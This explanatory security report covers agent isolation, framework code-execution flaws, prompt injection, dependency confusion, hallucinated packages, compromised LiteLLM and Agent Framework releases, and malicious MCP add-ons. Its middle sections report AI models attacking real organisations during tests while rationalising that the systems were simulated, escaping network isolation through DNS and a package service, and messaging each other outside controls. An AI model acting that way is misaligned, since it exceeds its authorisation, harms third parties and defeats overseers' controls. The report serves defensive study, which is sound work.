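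Three controls limit the harm this code can do. A login requirement limits who can submit code, a sandbox limits which files and credentials the code can reach, and a network restriction limits which other machines it can contact. If a hidden instruction in the quarterly report gets the model to write a program that collects passwords, the login requirement doesn't help, because the employee logged in properly. A sandbox that holds no passwords leaves the program nothing to collect. If someone has left a password in the sandbox, a network restriction can still stop the program from sending it out. The login requirement matters most against a stranger who finds the agent's server on the internet, since it can stop the attack before any code runs.

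### Langflow and code from strangers

Attackers have exploited at least two Langflow flaws that let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a feature that validates users' code, where the server would execute code sent by an outsider. GCVE's vulnerability database entry (2025) gives a publication date of 7 April 2025, lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected and classes the flaw as missing authentication.

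MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE* (2025) records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, four weeks after publication. Attacks may have started earlier, since this is the date of listing, not of the first attack. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on 17 March 2026. About 20 hours later, the first attempts to exploit it reached decoy servers that the security company Sysdig runs to record attacks. An attacker first extracted sensitive data from one of these servers just under 25 hours after disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026).

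Sysdig recorded attacks on its decoy servers from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four addresses appeared within minutes of each other and sent identical code, so Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled all four. If so, there were at most three attackers. The decoys therefore provide good evidence of how quickly attacks began, but little evidence of how many real servers attackers broke into.

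Sysdig treats the 2026 flaw as distinct from the 2025 one, so a company that had installed the 2025 fix could not assume it was safe. In both cases, however, the server ran submitted code, and a route to that code lacked a login check. Developers have to remember the check on every such route, whereas a sandbox around the code would limit the damage whichever route an attacker used. In the 2026 case, the server ran the code without a sandbox.

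When Sysdig published its findings, CISA had not yet added the second flaw to its catalogue, so a company that waited for the listing before patching would have left its server open to attacks that were already happening. Even a company that patches weekly could easily miss a 20-hour window. Keeping the server off the public internet is safer because it protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

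Neither attack needed a model to run, so, as with a hostile checkpoint, trained refusals and guardrails had nothing to act on.

### Semantic Kernel and code from the model

Microsoft (2026) described two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel. In both, the dangerous input came through the model, and an attacker could use prompt injection to take control of the machine running the agent.

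CVE-2026-26030 affected a search tool. In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asks for hotels in Paris, and the model calls the tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserts that value into a line of Python and executes it to filter the hotels, so text from the model could run as code.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger. The framework rejected any line containing certain forbidden names before running it, and it also removed Python's built-in functions. But the list of names was incomplete, and Microsoft's researchers found a way around both protections. The repaired version relies mainly on lists of what is allowed, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few approved functions. This is sounder because Python is so flexible that a developer can hardly list every dangerous expression.

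An agent was vulnerable only if it used a version of Semantic Kernel's Python package earlier than 1.39.4 and relied on the search filter of the in-memory data store in its default configuration. The attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) nevertheless gives the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10. MITRE published this record on 19 February, which gave operators who followed such records eleven weeks to upgrade before Microsoft published its detailed account.

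CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, let an attacker bypass a sandbox without breaking its isolation. Semantic Kernel's plugin runs the model's Python in an isolated cloud environment, and helper functions on the agent's own machine copy files in and out. The developers accidentally labelled the download helper as a tool that the model could call. The model could choose where on the machine to save a file, and no code checked the location. An attacker who influenced that choice could plant a program on the machine, outside the sandbox.

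Version 1.71.0 removed the model's access to the download helper and added a check that restricts downloads to permitted folders. The upload helper had a similar weakness in both the .NET and Python versions, which could expose files such as credentials by copying them into the sandbox. Microsoft made the new upload protections opt-in.

Upgrading does not show whether someone exploited a flaw earlier. Microsoft advises operators to work out when each agent was vulnerable, then search the machine's records from that period for unexpected programs and outgoing connections. If they find any, they should treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace the credentials the agent could reach.

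### CrewAI and the sandbox that changed without notice

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run the model's code in Docker, software that isolates programs in containers. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox that relied on restrictions within Python. That sandbox failed to block a standard module that code could use to escape. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) assigns CVE-2026-2275 to the unsafe fallback and CVE-2026-2287 to the failure to check that Docker was still running.

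CrewAI disputed part of this, replying that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. But it acknowledged that users might expect Docker isolation throughout and that the silent switch could leave code less isolated than they thought. An operator could have tested the sandbox when installing the agent, found that it worked, and lost it months later when Docker crashed.

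The same note covers two flaws in other tools. CVE-2026-2286 let an attacker use CrewAI's search tools to reach internal company or cloud services, because the tools did not properly validate web addresses. CVE-2026-2285 let an attacker read files on the server through a tool that accepted any file path.

CrewAI originally planned to block the missing module and consider an option to refuse to run code without Docker. By 20 May 2026, it had removed the Code Interpreter Tool, begun telling developers to use external sandboxes, and added checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. CrewAI says current releases fix all four flaws, which supersedes the CERT Coordination Center's earlier warning that no complete patch was available. Developers can still turn on a setting that allows unsafe paths, so auditors should look for it.

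| Flaw | What reached the privileged function | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | An outsider's code, with no model involved | Nothing, as the feature required no login |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | An outsider's code, with no model involved | Nothing, as there was no login check or sandbox |
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | A search value from the model | An incomplete list of forbidden names |
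| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592 | A file location from the model | Nothing |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-2275 and CVE-2026-2287 | A program from the model | A weak sandbox, whenever Docker was unavailable |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-2286 | A web address supplied during the run | Inadequate validation |
| CrewAI, CVE-2026-2285 | A file path supplied during the run | Nothing |

Ordinary code can check a city name or a file path against known good values, as Microsoft recommends. A whole program is much harder to check because harmful code can look legitimate, so the better protection is a sandbox that contains the program even if it is hostile.

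### Anthropic's tests on the real internet

Isolation can also fail when the framework has no flaw. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

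Anthropic reported the first three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. A false assumption about isolation had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Trying to reach an outside website before each test would probably have revealed it.

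The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. The company revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued their tasks recklessly.

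In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

To test whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual tool results to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that the model's stated belief was partly a rationalisation, though they cannot establish exactly what it "believed".

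Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The test design was partly to blame, since the prompt had not specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

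An internal research model stopped its attack once it had identified the systems as real, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions in tests where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. No isolation had failed in that case, so better isolation alone would not fix the model's conduct.

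Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to run without isolation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate could be quite different on real systems. All of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

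### What isolation should not depend on

Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, but only the network configuration could ensure that. Neither isolation nor monitoring should depend on what a model has been told or says it believes. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The company's new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

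Isolation should also not depend on a single barrier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that the models reached the internet through an internal service for downloading software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also used the service to exchange messages. It was probably available inside the barrier because it had a legitimate purpose.

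OpenAI then redesigned its network so that a single compromised workload could not gain internet access on its own, according to SecurityWeek. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off after about 12 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

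OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the measures that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models offline, inside three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through these layers. Monitors check all output from these models, and if they detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically.

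These measures are strictest during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training. Research can also involve unusually large experiments, including one in which OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on a mathematical problem.

A stop command should not depend on the program it is meant to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in an experiment. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, if the employee who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop the run, it would have ended roughly 16 minutes after the agent first got online, rather than two and a half hours. An agent can still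 send out a lot of data in 16 minutes.

OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. CrewAI's tool instead kept running with weaker protection when it lost access to Docker, so a routine fault could silently remove the isolation.

Most agents in everyday use cannot be fully isolated. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring. The emailing agent likewise needs access to a mail server, but its operator can still run any code the model writes in a separate sandbox with no network access or mailbox credential, and let only the calculated growth rates out.

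## How package managers come to install the wrong code

An operator can sandbox the code a model writes, but the packages that make up the agent itself usually run outside the sandbox. A package manager fetches those packages using a list of names. If it picks the wrong file for a name, hostile code can enter the application without anyone attacking the model or finding a flaw in the framework.

### From a name to a file

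pip, the standard installer for Python, starts with the developer's list of requirements. Each one is a name, often with a version range such as "1.0 or later". pip looks up the name in one or more package registries, which it calls indexes. According to pip's documentation, it then installs the latest version that fits the range.

pip then does the same for the rest of the dependency tree. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite earlier research which found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Version ranges also mean that the same list can produce different files on different days.

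A package's code can run when the application imports it, or earlier, during installation, if the package arrives as source code that pip has to build. pip's *Secure installs* warns that by default pip runs arbitrary code from packages and does not check for remote tampering. Installation code may run on a developer's laptop, where a sandbox around the finished agent gives no protection. Developers can tell pip to accept only ready-built packages, but the code in those packages can still run on import.

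### One name on two indexes

Suppose the company that runs the emailing agent keeps a private package, acme-report-tools, on an internal index. The package parses the company's quarterly reports, and its current version is 1.4.0. The agent also needs public packages, so the developer configures pip to use PyPI, with the internal index as an extra. An outsider who learns the private package's name could publish a package with the same name on PyPI and number it 99.0.0.

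pip gives no index priority over another. It gathers the versions from all of them and takes the highest that fits, so it installs the outsider's package. This is dependency confusion, and the result depends on the settings:

| Settings, when the agent needs acme-report-tools | What the installer chooses |
|---|---|
| pip with both indexes, "1.0 or later" | The public 99.0.0 |
| pip with the internal index only, "1.0 or later" | The private 1.4.0 |
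| uv (another Python installer) with the internal index as an extra, "1.0 or later" | The private 1.4.0 |
| pip with both indexes, exactly 1.4.0 | Either file, if the outsider also publishes a 1.4.0 |
| pip with both indexes, exactly 1.4.0, plus the private file's hash | The private 1.4.0, or an error |

Pip treats two files with the same name and version as interchangeable, so pinning an exact version is not enough to ensure that it installs the right code. This is reasonable when the indexes are copies of each other, but not when anyone can publish to one of them.

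pip's behaviour has had its own identifier, CVE-2018-20225, for years. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, confirms that the problem remains and reports that the maintainers have declined to change it, despite a CVSS score of 7.8. A fully updated copy of pip is therefore still exposed if a developer uses this setting.

### Birsan's disclosure and the PyTorch incident

In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had used this method to run his own code inside large companies. He reached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal and Tesla, and received $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). According to the security company Duo, most of the companies had more than a thousand employees, and Birsan thought this was because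 large organisations use more internal packages.

Birsan found the names of private packages in public places, such as forum posts and package files. The best source was the JavaScript that companies publish on their websites, which can include these names, so companies can't rely on keeping them secret.

The companies fixed the problem one repository or build at a time, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of supply-chain attacks. No central patch was possible because the fault lay in how each company had configured its installer. Less than two years later, the same thing happened to a major machine learning project.

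PyTorch is a library for building and running AI models. Its developers publish experimental "nightly" builds on their own index, and in 2022 these needed a package called torchtriton from the same index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. According to PyTorch (2022), people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious version. The stable release was not affected.

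The malicious code collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent the data out in DNS queries, which a filter on web traffic would miss. The code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably had no data stolen. The uploader later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022).

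PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. They said the attack worked because PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. pip's documentation contradicts this, so pip more likely chose the malicious package because it had a higher version number.

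### No confirmed case in an agent framework

There appears to be no public record of dependency confusion compromising an agent framework in 2025 or 2026. The closest case began in spring 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included Claude Code's source code in an npm release, which revealed the names of internal packages. Someone then published empty packages on npm under five of those names. The Hacker News (2026) first reported this as preparation for an attack, but later updated the story to say that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself.

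The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Nesbitt (2026) points out that MCP servers, plugins and other agent add-ons come from the same registries as ordinary packages and inherit the same problems. The security company Xygeni (2026) counted more than 780 malicious packages in July 2026 and reported a sharp rise in attacks on AI tools, as well as separate dependency confusion campaigns against businesses and cryptocurrency projects. Nothing about agent frameworks would prevent attackers from using dependency confusion against AI tools too.

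### Look-alike names and invented names

In dependency confusion, the developer requests the right package name, but the installer fetches the package from the wrong source. A "typosquat" is a package with a look-alike name, which the installer correctly fetches when someone requests that name by mistake. Bagmar and Saraf cite a researcher who recorded 45,334 installations of such packages in two weeks across three registries.

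Language models have added another source of wrong names, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent and register them. In *We Have a Package for You!*, the main measurement of this problem, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on popular packages. They took package names from install commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages the code or task needed. They counted any name missing from the registries' lists as invented.

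Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, to see whether the inventions were random. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The repeated names are dangerous because an attacker can predict them.

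*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reused the prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, and DeepSeek was no worse than the commercial models. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists.

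Small models still invent package names much more often than larger ones. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python package names, compared with 12.6% for a version with 6.7 billion.

An agent that tries to install one of the invented names will usually get an error, because few of them lead to a real package so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

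Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished ones. However, the test was too small to reliably detect any increase smaller than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

Invented package names have already appeared in instructions for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the nonexistent npm package react-codeshift to a set of model-written "skills", instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. Developers had copied the files into 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 with a harmless package, which was then downloaded one to four times a day. He attributes the downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts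 don't identify who made the requests.

### What coding agents notice

Agents that set up software projects can install packages themselves, often without a person reading the command first. Bagmar and Saraf put traps into the setup files of ordinary-looking Python projects and asked coding agents to install everything. An agent "caught" a trap if it avoided or flagged the package before installing it. These are the results for six of the nine combinations of model and harness:

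| Model and harness | Missing hyphen in a name | Dependency confusion | Untrusted index on the same machine | Untrusted index on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | 30/30 | 10/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19/30 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI | 25/30 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
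| Automatic choice, Cursor | 2/30 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Nearly all the agents corrected obviously misspelled package names, but most installed packages from an untrusted index in at least one of the two tests. Extra indexes are common in legitimate projects, so an unfamiliar one may not look suspicious.

In the dependency confusion test, the attacker controlled the extra index, and PyPI held the genuine copy of pytest, a popular testing tool. The extra index supplied an internal package the project needed, but it also offered a version 99.0.0 of pytest. Because pip prefers the highest version number regardless of which index offers it, the attack can also work with the attacker's package on PyPI and the genuine one on the extra index.

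The same model could catch an untrusted package index in one harness and miss it in another. When the index was hosted on the local machine, Opus 4.8 caught it in all ten Claude Code runs, but in only 9 of 30 runs in a larger Copilot test. When the index was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot than in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security instructions. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it doesn't establish which feature was responsible, because harnesses differ in many ways.

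Security instructions helped only with the problem they named. The most specific prompt raised the three Codex models' detection of an untrusted index hidden in a requirements file from 0% to 93%. Their detection of a package version with a known vulnerability stayed at 0%, because the prompt was about names and sources. Bagmar and Saraf found that an ordinary program that checks names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap.

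### What a substituted package can reach

The PyTorch incident shows that a substituted package can read environment variables, including an agent's keys. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agent imported a planted package to check that the installation had worked, and the package sent out the names of the environment variables.

A hostile package could bypass guardrails and logs that share its process and privileges, and it could probably tamper with them too. Python lets one package replace another's functions while a program is running, so a substituted acme-report-tools could delete log entries or make a guardrail approve every email. This is an inference from how Python works, as no documented incident shows a substituted package doing this to an agent. A separate program such as Khan's approval gate would be harder to tamper with, provided the agent's process had no other route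 to the mail server.

### Defences and the rules they change

The most direct defence against dependency confusion is to replace PyPI with the internal index, so that pip never finds the public version 99.0.0. The internal index then has to hold every package the agent needs, including indirect dependencies, or installation fails, as Pipenv's *Package Indexes* warns. Some private registries avoid this by forwarding requests for unknown names to PyPI, but this again allows the agent to install public packages with look-alike or invented names. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* proposes turning forwarding off by default.

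Another option is to change which index takes priority. uv, an installer from Astral, searches extra indexes before the default one and accepts versions only from the first index that has the package's name. This protects acme-report-tools while still allowing packages from PyPI. It would not help against a hostile extra index like the one in Bagmar and Saraf's test, whose package would be installed even with a lower version number. uv can also tie a package to a particular index, which is safer.

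*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposes a fix in Python's package registries that would let a project's owners declare which other indexes legitimately carry the project, so that installers can refuse unexplained duplicates. As of early 2026, the proposal had only provisional acceptance and depended on PyPI and others implementing it.

Reserving a name keeps others from publishing under it. PyTorch's developers did this with their dummy package, but a company would need a dummy package for each private name, which would reveal those names. npm's scopes are simpler, since an organisation that owns a prefix controls every name under it. Neither method stops someone from registering a slightly different name. OpenSSF's *Principles for Package Repository Security* therefore recommends that registries also act against look-alikes, such as by detecting similar names.

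An installer can reject a substituted file because its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, won't match the expected one. In pip's hash-checking mode, every package, including indirect dependencies, needs an exact version and a hash in the developer's own list. A hash from the package index doesn't count, because someone who replaced the file there could replace the hash too. Since version 26.2, developers can tell pip to check only the packages that have hashes, so auditors should look for that setting.

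Hash checking is the strongest of these defences if the list contains the right packages, but it can't detect a wrong one. If a developer or a model chose a look-alike package and recorded its hash, pip will install the same bad file every time. Each name therefore needs a review when someone adds it to the list. After that, hash checking stops pip from installing a file that differs from the reviewed one, even if an attacker later hijacks a genuine package.

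pip can also ignore files uploaded in the last few days, if the index records upload times. A seven-day wait would have outlasted the five-day torchtriton attack, although people who install nightly builds usually want the newest files.

The emailing agent has no reason to install anything while it runs, so its operator can install packages beforehand from a reviewed list with hashes, then block the running agent from reaching any registry. A coding agent does need to install packages, and pip settings alone may not control where they come from. In another of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project's build file switched pip to a configuration with an untrusted index, and most of the agents accepted the change. A network rule that allows only the company's registry would block that index. The operator should treat the company's registry as part of the isolation barrier, since OpenAI's models escaped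 their test through an internal package service.

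## Compromised releases and agent add-ons

An installer can fetch the right package from the right registry and still install hostile code. A registry such as PyPI accepts a new version from anyone who holds the project's publishing credential, so anyone who steals it can publish under the trusted name. An attacker can also break into the build system, the machines that turn source code into the published file, and make the project's normal process produce a hostile release. A maintainer who turns hostile can publish malicious code without breaking into anything.

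Hash checking keeps out a new hostile release, but only until the developer next upgrades.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives developers one interface to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used a publishing token leaked through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this route as likely but unconfirmed. It also reports that the attacker bypassed the project's build process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

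LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download numbers better. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, and PyPI estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. That rate would produce about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes and about 258,000 in 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is probably much lower than 119,000, since one automated build system can download the same package many times.

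A bug in the malware helped expose the attack. According to Trend Micro, it made the malware start new processes in an endless loop, which crashed machines. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports 79 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 72 minutes later. Without the bug, the package might have stayed online much longer.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attacker used a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the attack, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories, wipe 182 personal ones and make 70 private ones public.

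What the malware stole is much less clear. It looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Schaumann (2026) reports in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that it also installed a backdoor. Neither PyPI nor the maintainers estimate how many credentials the attacker obtained. G DATA (2026) reports that the names of affected companies came out only in August, and warns that thieves may wait before using what they stole.

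The maintainers warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, but they did not count the affected projects. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image installs from a fixed list of versions.

The maintainers replaced their credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate and paused new releases. They compared earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the source code and found no other altered releases. On 30 March they published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system.

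### What a model router can see and change

Code that steals credentials is especially dangerous in a model router, because the router also handles much of what an agent reads and writes. In the running example, LiteLLM would receive the employee's request, the text of the quarterly report and every reply from the model. Penligent, a security company, notes that LiteLLM is often close to model providers' keys, prompt logs and the settings for MCP connections.

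A hostile router could also change the messages. If the application uses LiteLLM to reach both its main model and a second model that judges tool calls, like the one Ge tested, the router could change the judge's "BLOCK" to "ALLOW". It could also add a tool call to the main model's reply, and the framework would run it as if the model had written it. Or it could send the request to a model that refuses less often.

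No published account of the March attack describes this kind of tampering, and the malware seems to have targeted credentials. Still, an attacker who can run code inside the router could do it. A fixed rule in a separate program, such as a list of permitted recipients, would protect better than a second model because it does not depend on a reply that passes through the router.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

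On 17 November 2026, an attacker published hostile versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, dates version 1.26.1 to 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 to 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30. At the package's usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, there would have been roughly 220 downloads in those 55 minutes. This is only an estimate, but it suggests a far smaller incident than LiteLLM's.

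Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got in. The project's repository contained no matching release, and version 1.26.1 lacked the source archive that normally accompanies a release. The attacker therefore probably built the file elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as happened with LiteLLM. Taylor (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirms that the uploads were unauthorised but does not explain how they happened.

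The hostile code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used the framework. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* points out that the packages also installed the framework's genuine core, so applications kept working and users had little reason to suspect anything. Outside researchers still noticed quickly, and the security company OX Security was already studying version 1.26.1 when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2.

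The malware collected passwords and keys, especially for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and sent them to a free public website for testing web requests. Read found that the site had captured at most 50 submissions, though each could contain several working credentials. The malware also tried to obtain new Azure tokens. KBY Technologies cites an analysis that found one kind of request was malformed and would have failed. It also reports that the security company StepSecurity had not confirmed that any token was issued.

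The compromise affected only the package named agent-framework, not Microsoft's other Agent Framework packages for Python, its .NET packages or Semantic Kernel. Taylor advises anyone who installed a hostile version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean image. Companies also have to search their own caches and internal mirrors, because removing a file from PyPI does not delete the copies. Microsoft took the project's GitHub repository offline as a precaution and, as of 25 November, still had no date for reopening it.

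Attackers can also reach developers without going through a registry. In June 2026, Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers compromised them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*). Malware in the projects could steal developers' credentials when they opened the projects in their AI coding applications (Сизов, 2026, *Інструменти Microsoft з відкритим кодом були зламані, що дозволило викрасти паролі розробників*). It is not known how many people downloaded the projects.

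### Add-ons that the model reads

An ordinary package supplies code for the application to run. An MCP server also supplies a name and description for each tool, which the framework puts into the model's input so that the model can choose between tools. A skill contains instructions for the model and may include scripts. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in the text, a form of prompt injection, or pair malicious code with a harmless description. A content filter might catch the instruction but would not inspect the code.

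The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions worked as described, but that version 1.0.16 secretly copied every email to an address the package's developer controlled. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

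In this case the maintainer seems to have turned hostile, so there was no stolen credential to detect. The emailing agent's other controls would not have helped much either, because the guardrail and the employee would both have approved a correct email to the finance team before the server added the hidden copy.

Skills have the same problem. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it checked on ClawHub, a public store of skills for the assistant OpenClaw. Most contained instructions for the user to install malware disguised as a prerequisite.

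### 253 bugs in 118 MCP servers

An MCP server that isn't malicious can still be dangerous if its code doesn't check the input the model sends. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) started from 13,875 MCP server listings. They kept Python and JavaScript projects that had at least ten GitHub stars and that they could get running, which left 273 servers.

Their program used each tool's description to work out which inputs the tool should reject. For example, a tool described as reading files in one folder should reject a path outside it. The program sent each tool unsuitable inputs for 60 seconds, with longer runs on 34 servers, and recorded a possible bug when the tool accepted one or did something unsafe. The researchers checked the 508 candidates by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers.

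| Type of bug | Number | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Hostile text comes back unaltered in the tool's result |
| Path traversal | 64 | Access to files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | False entries in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Connections to addresses the server should not contact |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Data leaving the server |
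| Command injection | 3 | Running system commands |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Data remaining on disk after use |

The researchers found bugs in 43% of the servers, but the share that an attacker could take over may be smaller, because 173 of the 253 bugs are reflected output or log injection, which are often less serious than the others. Reflected output matters mainly if another program, such as a web browser, treats the text as code. Log injection deserves more attention in an agent than it usually gets, because false entries could mislead someone investigating what the agent did.

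Publicly registered flaws look more severe, probably because researchers are more likely to request a CVE for a serious flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 MCP vulnerabilities among CVE records up to February 2026, most of them rated high or critical.

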